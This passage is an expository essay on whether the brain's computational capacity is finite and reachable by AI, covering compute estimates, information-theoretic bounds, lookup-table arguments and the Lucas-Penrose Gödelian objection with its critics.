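# Whether the Human Brain's Computational Complexity Has an Upper Bound That AI Systems Could Reach

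## What it means for the brain to have an upper bound

The human brain is a finite organ that weighs about 1.5 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and contains around 100 billion nerve cells. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether its abilities also have a finite measure, and whether a computer could reach that measure. The question has become practical in artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil tried to predict when human-level machines would arrive by asking when computer hardware would be "equivalent" to a brain. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "complexity", "upper bound" and "equivalent" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

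### Neurons and machines

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Its inputs typically arrive on branching extensions called dendrites, where they raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down a long projection, the axon, to junctions with other cells, called synapses. There, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect changes with the past activity of both neurons, which is one of the main ways experience alters the brain. A human brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. Neurons also influence one another through slower chemical signals and direct electrical contact, and other cells, called glia, play a part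 too, but neuroscientists disagree about how much these add.

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts simplified this picture by treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices can perform simple calculations (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). Today's artificial neural networks descend from that idea. They consist of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters, which people often compare to the strengths of synapses.

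To say that a machine does the same thing as a brain, we need a way to describe behaviour separately from the mechanism that produces it. An input-output function does this by giving the rule for which behaviour follows each history of inputs. For example, a lamp with a single push-button is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number. The rule doesn't include wires or springs, so very different mechanisms can implement it. A brain's inputs come through the senses, and its outputs are movements, including speech and typing.

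*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, describes human abilities in terms of inputs and outputs. One of its sample tasks is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, output code that solves it. Another is to read a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, output a review as good as the average referee's. Task performance in this sense doesn't depend on how the output is produced. It also excludes consciousness and moral status, to the extent that these are something other than a relation between inputs and outputs.

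The lamp is also a finite-state machine, which is a device with a fixed, finite number of internal states and a rule for moving between them. The lamp has two states, and each press switches it to the other. It keeps no record of whether it has been pressed three times or 301 times. With a thousand states it could count to 999, but counting higher would take more states. For the same reason, no finite-state machine can check whether a row of left brackets is followed by an equal number of right brackets if the row can be any length.

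A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, removes that restriction. It too has a finite rule book, but it reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes an example of a machine that adds, in which a row of *n* + 1 strokes stands for the number *n*. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with four strokes, a gap and five strokes. It erases the leftmost stroke, moves right to the gap and fills it, then returns to the left end and erases another stroke. The eight remaining strokes stand for 7.

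Turing machines can solve every computable problem with these small steps, according to the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept. The thesis concerns what a machine can compute, not how it does so. Turing also proved that no Turing machine can solve certain problems, such as deciding, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable in that logic. His definition of computability deliberately ignores the resources a computation needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

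Real computers can do only a limited amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format similar to scientific notation, so working out 3.2 × 1.5 takes one FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This measure is convenient but incomplete, because a machine's arithmetic units sit idle if it cannot store the information it needs or move it quickly enough.

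### Two senses of "complexity" and five questions

In computer science, a problem's complexity is how fast the time and memory needed to solve it grow with its size. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* uses jigsaws as an example. Suppose the pieces carry no helpful pattern and the only method is to try every order. Ten pieces can fill ten places in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty pieces can fill twenty places in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A finished puzzle, however, can be checked almost at a glance. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it with time and memory that grow no faster than a polynomial in its size, such as the square or the cube. Trying every order does not meet this standard, because the number of orders grows faster than any polynomial.

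*Quanta* uses the looser sense, roughly that a great deal is going on, when it credits the brain with "astounding cellular diversity and networked complexity". The two senses probably have little to do with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, there is no current consensus on whether the "complexity" of non-linear or chaotic physical systems is related to any of the notions in computer science. Strictly speaking, a single brain has no computational complexity, since it is one object and not a family of problems of increasing size, though the problems it solves do. So a long list of cell types is not evidence that the brain solves intractable problems.

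Once the loose sense is unpacked, at least five separate questions come out of it:

1. What can the brain compute at all? Speed is irrelevant here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) defines a computable problem as one that a computing device can solve "in principle", and on that standard a slow computer with enough memory is the equal of a fast one.
2. How much does the brain store? The answer is a number of bits.
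3. How many operations does it perform? The answer is a rate, once somebody has settled what counts as an operation.
4. How much of its biology matters? A model might have to include every ion channel, or it might get by with a crude summary of each neuron, and still produce the same behaviour.
5. How hard are its abilities to find by training? In machine learning, engineers do not write the finished program. They adjust a network's parameters over a very large number of trials.

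Knowing how much computation it takes to run a brain-like system rarely settles how much memory the system needs or how much computation it takes to find one. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once simulated a brain without enough memory to store its synaptic strengths, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He had to use extra operations to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Finding a system can also take far more computation than running it. On figures that Carlsmith cites, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP for each picture, while training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. A computer that could easily run a brain-like program may therefore have far too little computing power to discover one.

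### Three readings of "upper bound"

The phrase "upper bound" can refer to a limit on the brain itself, meaning the most bits that any organ of its size, energy supply and construction could store, or the most operations it could carry out each second. It can also mean an amount of computing that would be enough for a machine with the right program to do whatever the brain does. People sometimes use it to mean a limit on human achievement, with theories and proofs beyond it that humanity will never reach.

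Getting from a limit on the brain to an amount of computation that is enough for a machine requires an extra premise. Suppose the brain performs at most *U* operations per second. If *k* FLOP are enough to reproduce each operation, and a system built from these reproductions would behave as the brain does, then *k* × *U* FLOP/s is enough. Without a value for *k*, the limit on the brain gives no figure for the machine.

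A limit on one brain also doesn't translate directly into a limit on what people can achieve, because they write things down, build instruments and divide work among thousands of people over centuries. For a single brain, Carlsmith looks for enough computation to match a typical brain on each task it can perform, which need not be enough for a "superbrain" at the human peak in every field at once.

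Most discussion of AI depends on reading the upper bound as an amount that is enough. Carlsmith uses an analogy to show what such a bound can establish. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether she has enough bricks. A bridge already crosses the river. If it is made of bricks, she can count them; if it is steel, she can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. If she arrives at 100,000, she has good reason to think that 100,000 bricks are enough. She still does not know the minimum, because she has studied one example and not the theory of efficient bridges.

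An estimate based on the brain's neurons and synapses can show that some amount of computing would be enough to do what the brain does, but not that a machine needs that much. Carlsmith tentatively guesses that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. If he is right, an estimate based on the brain is closer to the true minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

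### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

If the old bridge in the analogy is steel, we can't say how many bricks it is *equivalent* to until somebody explains what the number is for. Carlsmith thinks that talk of computing power "equivalent to the human brain" has the same defect. He sorts the possible meanings into four groups, all of which have problems.

The simplest definition of the bound is the least computing needed to match the brain's task performance by any method. This definition fits the question of whether machines could ever do what people do. But the amount depends on how efficient the best possible program would be, and the brain is only one example, which is weak evidence about that.

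Another option is to require that the machine also work in a brain-like way, but it is hard to say how brain-like it must be. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that can run the video game *Donkey Kong*. To estimate how much computing it takes to play the game "the way the 6502 does it", one engineer might copy every transistor, another only the logic gates, and a third might keep the general layout and redesign the arithmetic circuits. Each would get a different number, and nothing about the chip makes one of them the right choice. The choice is harder with brains, because nobody has a complete description of the corresponding levels.

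A third family of meanings concerns how much computing would be needed to run a system that people, or some training procedure, could actually find. Carlsmith's favourite version is the amount that the first human-built systems to perform these tasks will use. This is the most useful concept for predicting when such systems will arrive, but it is very hard to estimate from neuroscience because it depends on which kinds of research and training produce which kinds of system.

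The remaining proposals measure the brain as one would a computer, by the number of operations it performs per second. But that number depends on what counts as an operation, since the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses, and either could qualify. A more promising variant is based on the most demanding useful task that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get the device to do. This gives the right answer for a V100, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Applying it to a brain requires first deciding what counts as programming. Teaching a person through conversation and books presumably does, but rewiring the cells one by one might turn the brain into a different device.

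Task performance alone is the right standard for whether AI systems *could* match the brain, and from here on "matching the brain" means matching its task performance. Whether they *will* match it depends on what people can find.

### The main positions

Four positions recur in the debate.

One view is that the brain is bounded and machines can reach the bound. It consists of three claims: that the brain's input-output function is computable, that a finite amount of computing is enough to carry it out, and that engineers can find a program that does so. Carlsmith assumes only the first, that sufficiently powerful computers could in principle perform every cognitive task that people can. He describes this assumption as widely shared among scientists and does not defend it.

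Others accept that the brain is bounded but hold that its abilities may stay out of reach because finding the right program could be too hard. Carlsmith (2020) allows for this in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, where he writes that the task could be "extremely (even prohibitively) difficult in practice", even with computers able to run the program.

Some deny that the mind is computable. John Lucas and Roger Penrose, for instance, used Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems to argue that human thought does something no Turing machine can do.

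The last position is that human thought has no fixed limit, regardless of the brain's size. Its proponents argue that a speaker can form an endless variety of sentences, or that there seems to be no final explanation that humans could reach.

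## The argument that the brain is a finite system turning inputs into outputs

People who defend Carlsmith's assumption that the brain's input-output function is computable usually start from the fact that the brain is finite. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The brain is a physical system of finite size and energy.
2. Any such system has only finitely many distinguishable states.
3. What the brain does next depends on its present state and its inputs, perhaps with some chance mixed in.
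4. So over a finite life the brain carries out a finite input-output function. It could receive only finitely many different histories of input, and each has a response, or a set of odds for different responses.
5. Some computer could carry out that function too.

Step 5 is the safest. If there are finitely many cases, a programmer could in principle list the right response to each, and a machine could compute the function by looking up responses in the list. This holds however strange the laws behind the responses are. The problems that Turing proved unsolvable, such as provability in first-order logic, all involve infinitely many cases. For any fixed million statements of that logic, some machine prints the right answers, even if nobody knows which machine.

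Step 1 fails if thought depends on something non-physical, such as a soul. Anyone who thinks it doesn't could still doubt steps 2 to 4.

### How many states a brain can have

The usual support for step 2 is the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of space can hold, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in the early 1980s:

*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

Here *I* is the number of bits, *R* is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, *E* is the system's total energy (including the energy equivalent of its mass), *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light.

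*The limits of information* (Freiberger, 2014), an article based on an interview with Bekenstein, explains how he derived the limit by thinking about black holes. An object's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside, and therefore how many bits it takes to specify the actual arrangement. The total entropy of an isolated system never falls. When a package is lowered into a black hole, the outside world loses the package's entropy, so the black hole's entropy must rise by at least as much. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and physicists can calculate the smallest possible increase in area for a package of a given mass and radius. The package can't hold more entropy than this increase would make up for, because the total would then fall. Any object could in theory be dropped into a black hole, so the limit applies to every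 object.

For something whose energy is nearly all mass, the formula reduces to a constant times mass times radius. Lokhorst (2000), in *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine*, the slides of a talk by a philosopher, gives the constant as about 2.577 × 10⁴³ bits per metre per kilogram. A brain of 1.5 kilograms would fit in a sphere with a radius of about 6.7 centimetres, so the limit is

2.577 × 10⁴³ × 1.5 × 0.067 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

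The number of distinguishable states is at most 2 raised to that power. Lokhorst concludes that every physical system is a finite automaton, another name for a finite-state machine. On this view, his own body can't contain a Turing machine because it has no room for an endless tape.

He also raises the objection that the bound came from black-hole physics, and physicists still have no complete theory of quantum gravity. He answered in 2000 that the derivation had survived 20 years of scrutiny. That answer is stronger now, because Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound within quantum field theory in 2008.

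The bound limits a brain to a finite number of distinguishable states, meaning states that a measurement could reliably tell apart. Strictly, the brain could still be in infinitely many states, because a quantum system can be in a blend of its distinguishable states, and these blends vary continuously. For behaviour, the finite number should be enough, because two blends that are close enough together give almost the same odds for everything that happens next.

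However, 2.6 × 10⁴² bits is useless as an estimate of human thought, because the formula includes the brain's mass and radius but nothing about its neurons. Any object of the same mass and size would get the same figure, including a dead brain. Nearly all the energy in the calculation is the rest energy of atomic nuclei, which the brain does not use to think.

Other limits show how loose the Bekenstein bound is. According to *Computational capacity of the universe*, the bits available to a system cannot exceed its thermodynamic entropy divided by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If we treat the brain as 1.5 kilograms of water at room temperature, its entropy is about 5,800 joules per kelvin and the limit is roughly 6 × 10²⁶ bits, about 4 × 10¹⁵ times smaller than the Bekenstein figure. Most of those bits describe the thermal motion of individual molecules. Zheng and Meister (2024)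 estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that 5 × 10¹⁴ bits would specify the strength of every synapse, and they regard that as a vast overestimate of what the brain holds.

A ceiling can also be too high to be useful, such as the amount of information in a black hole as big as the brain, which depends only on surface area. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) puts this at 8 × 10⁶⁷ bits, about 53 orders of magnitude above the number of synapses, and concludes that it settles nothing about the brain. Bekenstein described his own limit as "a very big bound, but it's a finite bound", and step 2 requires only that the bound be finite.

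Freiberger infers that, because a complete description of a brain is finite, a computer could in theory recreate the brain entirely. This skips a step, because a complete description at one instant gives the brain's state but not the rules for how that state changes. With finitely many states, the rules are also finite, but a list of which state follows which could have up to 2^(2.6 × 10⁴²) entries, so a simulation would need laws that somebody can write down and compute.

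### Continuous signals and noise

The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies smoothly, so it has infinitely many possible values. If the brain could use all of them, a machine with finitely many states would fail to capture some of what the brain does.

The mathematician Claude Shannon supplied the standard answer in 1948, when he founded information theory. Suppose that a cell's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and that random disturbances shift it by about 1 millivolt. A receiving cell then has no way to tell 40.0 millivolts from 40.1, since noise alone could account for the difference. It can separate perhaps a hundred levels, which amounts to between six and seven bits per reading. The general formula for a channel with this kind of noise is

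*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies the channel carries, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. When the signal is already strong, doubling its power adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of *B*. As long as there is some noise and the signal has limited power and bandwidth, the capacity is finite. In *T* seconds, a receiver can reliably tell apart about 2^(*CT*) different messages.

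Measurements on real cells agree with this. The light-sensitive cones in the human eye respond with a continuously varying voltage, but each cone transmits only about 270 bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister. Most neurons in the brain communicate by spikes, each of which carries about two bits. A similar limit may apply to a whole person. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes work by Card, Moran and Newell in which people's performance on certain computer tasks followed a similar logarithmic pattern.

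Shannon's capacity is an upper limit, and neurons may stay well below it. *Advances in Shannon-based communications and computations approaches to understanding information processing*, an editorial in a neuroscience journal, notes that one code that approaches this limit uses blocks of 10 million bits. At a million bits per second, a receiver would have to wait ten seconds for a block to arrive before it could begin decoding, which is too long for an animal that needs to dodge a predator.

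Noise also limits what a network of continuous units can compute. Lokhorst cites a 1999 result by Wolfgang Maass and Eduardo Sontag that networks with common kinds of noise are in general only as powerful as noisy finite-state machines, which cannot even do everything that noiseless ones can. For example, if each press of the push-button lamp has a small chance of leaving it in the wrong state, then after enough presses its state is almost no guide to whether the number of presses was odd. Some theorists have claimed that networks with real-valued weights could compute more than a Turing machine, but those networks need weights of unlimited precision, which noise would destroy.

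Lokhorst concedes that little is known about how neurons process information, but replies that the results are very general. Even with noise, a difference too small for any cell to detect could still grow until it changes a decision. If such differences are random, though, they add only chance to behaviour.

### Chance, history and the body

Someone who faces the same question twice, in as nearly the same state as possible, may answer differently, so a history of inputs does not always determine a single response. To account for this, each history can be given a probability for each possible response. The machine can then use a source of random numbers to select a response according to those probabilities, which need only enough decimal places that nobody could notice the error in a lifetime.

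Matching a person's task performance requires even less. A referee might write slightly different reviews on Monday and Tuesday, and both could be good. A machine that matches her has to produce reviews of that standard, but it doesn't need to reproduce the probability of each sentence she might write.

A person's response also depends on a long past, and *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) bases an objection on this. The paper assigns about 200,000 bits to each "frame" of conscious experience and assumes 15 distinguishable frames per second, which comes to 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits over 100 years. It argues that a lifetime of conscious experience requires at least this much information because each frame has to be considered in relation to earlier ones.

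But a system can depend on its whole history without keeping a record of it. Every past press affects whether the lamp is on now, and one bit is enough to store that effect. People also seem to retain little of what they see. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner party guests to close their eyes and describe the scene they were just looking at. Even if a mind did need all 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits, that would be about 1.2 petabytes, which large data centres already hold. The figure might be a problem for a particular theory of how synapses store experience, but the total is still finite.

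One objection is that a brain does very little without a body. *From thought to action*, a review of the neurons that connect the brain to the spinal cord, describes what walking involves. Many muscles contract together; breathing, heart rate and blood pressure adjust before and during the movement; and the skin, joints, eyes and inner ears continuously send back signals that help correct it. It is hard to say what the brain's "output" would be without the rest of the body.

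One response is to apply the argument to the whole body. The Bekenstein limit for a 70-kilogram person inside a sphere with a radius of one metre is about 1.8 × 10⁴⁵ bits, which is larger than the limit for the brain but still finite. The surroundings then count as inputs. These inputs depend partly on the person's own outputs, because reaching for a cup changes what the eyes see, which changes the hand's next movement. However, a rule that gives a response to every possible history of inputs already covers the histories that the person brings about, just as a chess program has replies to the moves that its own moves provoke.

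A machine needs suitable sensors and limbs for physical tasks, whatever program it runs. These matter much less for tasks done through text. A person's surroundings can also serve as extra memory, as when someone thinks with pen and paper. The fixed limit on one brain's memory then doesn't apply to the person and the paper together.

### How fast information goes in and out

A shorter argument for step 4 doesn't depend on what happens inside the brain. If a lifetime of sensation contains finitely many distinguishable signals, and a lifetime of movement contains finitely many distinguishable actions, then the rule connecting them is finite. To estimate the size of that rule, we need the rates at which information enters and leaves the brain.

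Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second while the senses take in about 10⁹. Their measure of behaviour is

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*).

*H*(*A*) is the entropy of a person's actions, or an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. When someone types out a manuscript without mistakes, an observer who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero.

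Their main example is a typist who manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which matches the 10-bit figure because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

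Other activities give figures of a similar size:

| Activity | Where the figure comes from | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | one of about 2⁶⁵ positions in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Following a talk in English | 160 words per minute | about 13 |
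| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | one of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters per second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | speech rate times information density | 39 |
| Recognising objects | tests lasting half a second | 30–50 |

The authors consider the individual estimates reliable to within a factor of two, but the rows of the table differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is best read as an order of magnitude. They also note that the figure for speech includes much of the redundancy of language, and that the rate would be hard even to define for some activities, such as dancing and dreaming.

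The rate for the senses is based on the eye, whose six million cones, at 270 bits per second each, produce about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. The retina compresses this before sending it down the optic nerve. The nerve's million fibres fire at most about 50 times per second at two bits a spike, so they carry no more than about 10⁸ bits per second. *The restless brain* gives 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, only 10⁶ leaving it, and 100 or fewer reaching conscious awareness. The two figures for the optic nerve differ by a factor of up to a hundred, but in both accounts very little of the incoming data ends up in awareness or behaviour.

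The New York Times (2024) compared the estimate with the download speed of a typical American home, about 262 million bits per second. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called the work "wonderful and thought-provoking" and thought it revealed a basic upper limit on the brain. The main objection is about what the estimate leaves out. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at the university, thinks the findings are "airtight" for conscious tasks, but that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

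Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. That figure assumes 14 major groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. It shows that movement contains more detail than typing does, but it is not the same kind of measurement. A knee that is bent now will probably still be bent a tenth of a second later, and the joints move together, so much of the 465 bits is predictable. Zheng and Meister also exclude any variation that makes no difference to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The small corrections that keep someone upright count only if staying upright is part of the task, and Sauerbrei makes a good case that it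 often is.

A related objection is that the brain may absorb far more than 10 bits per second without the person noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. If the change amounted to learning that edges fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of the full 180, the kittens acquired log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information.

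That addresses only one of the ways unconscious experience could shape the brain. In their first preprint, Zheng and Meister conceded that the general idea can't be falsified, because behaviour is the only way to check what an animal has taken in, and behaviour is limited to 10 bits per second. The later version omits this passage, but the difficulty remains.

The rate of 10 bits per second reflects how many different things a person could do next, but it is a poor guide to how much computing the brain does to choose well among them. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so a player's choice conveys roughly five bits, whether the player thought for a second or an hour. In one of Zheng and Meister's own examples, the image-recognition network AlexNet needs 650,000 artificial neurons to extract 10 bits (the right label out of 1,000) from a picture of 1.2 million bits.

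### A lookup table for a whole life

We can use these rates to work out the size of the function in step 4. Eighty years is about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds. At 10 bits per second, a lifetime of behaviour comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about three gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Adding Paradromics' 465 bits per second for posture would bring the total to about 150 gigabytes.

This record covers only what one person did, but the input-output function must also cover what she would have done if somebody had asked her a different question. At 10⁹ bits per second, her senses deliver 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bits in 80 years. A table with a row for every possible sensory history would need about 2^(2.5 × 10¹⁸) rows, a number with around 7.5 × 10¹⁷ digits. Using the lower rate of the optic nerve would make the exponent about ten times smaller, but the table would still be far too large to build.

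*Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the universe can register about 10⁹⁰ bits. A table with a row for every possible input would have more than 10⁹⁰ rows once the input reached 300 bits, which the eye takes in within 0.3 microseconds. Even if the only input were another person's words, arriving at 10 bits per second, the table would need that many rows after half a minute of conversation.

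The philosopher Ned Block used such a table in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a typed conversation with a time limit, such as an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, and programmers store in a machine all those in which one side's contributions are sensible. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine gives sensible answers for the whole hour just by searching a list.

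Block thought it obvious that this machine has no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He was arguing against the view that being intelligent is just having the capacity to behave intelligently. One can doubt how much weight to give an intuition about a machine that could never exist, but Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, and he seems to be right that it is. Good conversation is still evidence of intelligence despite his example, because any real machine that fits in a room must be doing more than looking up replies in a complete list.

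Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a similar possibility in 1967, in a passage that Lokhorst quotes. Minsky wrote that one could in principle build a machine that behaved in every respect like a particular man for his whole life, by arranging for each sequence of stimuli he might receive to produce his proper response. Lokhorst uses this to argue that nothing in human behaviour requires more than a finite automaton. That is a fair conclusion about what the brain can compute at all, but such a machine would match a person's task performance only if somebody had already worked out what the person would do in every possible situation. The argument therefore doesn't show how to build a machine that could work this out itself.

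Finiteness also gives no reason to expect a machine smaller than a table listing the answer to every input. Consider rules that answer yes or no to every possible input of *n* bits. There are 2ⁿ inputs and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) such rules, but there are fewer than 2^(*L*+1) programs of at most *L* bits. Some rules must then need programs about 2ⁿ bits long, which is as long as the table itself. The same counting shows that almost all the rules need programs about that long.

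The brain's rule for turning inputs into outputs was not picked at random, and we know it has a compact mechanism because 1.5 kilograms of tissue carries it out on 20 watts. This compactness is much better evidence than the brain's finiteness that a machine of reasonable size could match the brain.

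## Arguments that the mind does what no computer can

A finite lookup table could in principle hold every response a person makes in a lifetime, so anyone who says that the brain does something uncomputable must mean an open-ended ability. A pocket calculator handles only the numbers that fit on its display, yet we describe it as following the rule for addition, which covers every number. A mathematician's methods of proof might likewise cover infinitely many statements, even though she will prove only a few of them. The claim is that no Turing machine follows the same rule as she does.

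Hypercomputation means computing what no Turing machine can. Lucas and Penrose argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can do this. Penrose also proposes that a physical process in protein tubes inside neurons might make it possible. Other theorists have shown that a network of idealised neurons could hypercompute if its connection strengths were infinitely precise.

### What Gödel proved

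A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a computer could check any proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

Gödel began by giving every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this is a proof of that formula" became a relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. For any system *F*, he then constructed a sentence *G*(*F*), with code number *g*, meaning that no number is the code of a proof in *F* of sentence *g*. *G*(*F*) is therefore true exactly when *F* doesn't prove it. If *F* did prove *G*(*F*), the proof would have a code number, and checking it is routine arithmetic, so *F* would also prove that such a number exists. That statement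 is the negation of *G*(*F*), so *F* would be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*(*F*), and *G*(*F*) is true.

This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside *F*. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that even elementary arithmetic proves the conditional "if *F* is consistent, then *G*(*F*)". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it would prove *G*(*F*), which a consistent *F* can't do. This gives Gödel's second theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

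### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, took these results to show that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of parts and kinds of operation, so the statements of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it can't produce that system's Gödel sentence.
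3. A human being can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no such machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine corresponds to a new formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence. She could also program the machine to add Gödel sentences without end. Lucas replies that this infinite list still has to come from a finite rule, and Gödel's method applies to the system that includes the rule. A source of random numbers doesn't help either, because the machine can use it only to choose among steps that are already valid.

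Turing had considered this kind of objection in 1950 and gave it little weight. He argued that a person who catches one machine in a mistake has won only a "petty triumph" over that machine, since another machine could have answered correctly. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming one definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then has to beat only that machine, just as every number has a larger one though no number is larger than all of them.

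According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument succeeds, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. Lucas's own conclusion is narrower, since he allows that people might someday create a mind out of "very, very complicated systems" of valves and relays. He would no longer call the result a machine, however, because its parts and starting state wouldn't determine what it could do.

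### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Step 3 is the weak one, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, which the machine cannot prove if it is consistent, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to be a model of her own mind, she has to know that she is consistent herself.

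People contradict themselves, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that humans might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit such machines, because an inconsistent system can prove every formula. Lucas answers that a person who worked that way would be willing to assert anything, whereas humans withdraw one of two contradictory statements once they notice the conflict. He therefore regards human inconsistencies as malfunctions rather than part of how people operate. He adds that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, which leaves a mind free to step outside the system and argue informally for its own consistency.

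This defence shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they know they have succeeded. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, turned out to contain a contradiction. A long record without any known contradiction is good evidence of consistency, but a machine could collect the same kind of evidence about itself. If informal confidence entitles a person to assert her Gödel sentence, we need a reason why a machine that draws informal conclusions can't assert its own.

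Lucas considers a machine of roughly this kind, which adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to trouble. He thinks Gödel's method still applies to it, because the machine must choose its new axioms by some rule. Putnam (1995), in a review of Roger Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, argues that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to programs that revise their conclusions, and he seems to be right. A machine can list a formal system's theorems without ever having to withdraw one. There may be no machine that can list the statements a self-correcting machine will keep forever, because an observer can never be sure that the machine won't withdraw a given statement later. Mathematicians also withdraw statements they once accepted.

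In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argues that Lucas's comparison between mind and machine uses "prove" in two senses. Gödel showed that the machine, which Benacerraf calls Maud, cannot prove its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules. Lucas can't prove the sentence from those axioms and rules either. He might give an informal proof from outside Maud's system, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out Maud doing something comparable.

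Benacerraf also notes that the theorem alone yields no philosophical conclusion. It typically shows that two or more assumptions can't all be true, and people then reject the one they already disliked. Here the assumptions are roughly that some machine produces exactly the arithmetic a person can prove, that she can identify this machine, and that she can know it is consistent. Lucas rejects the first, but someone else can keep it and reject either of the others.

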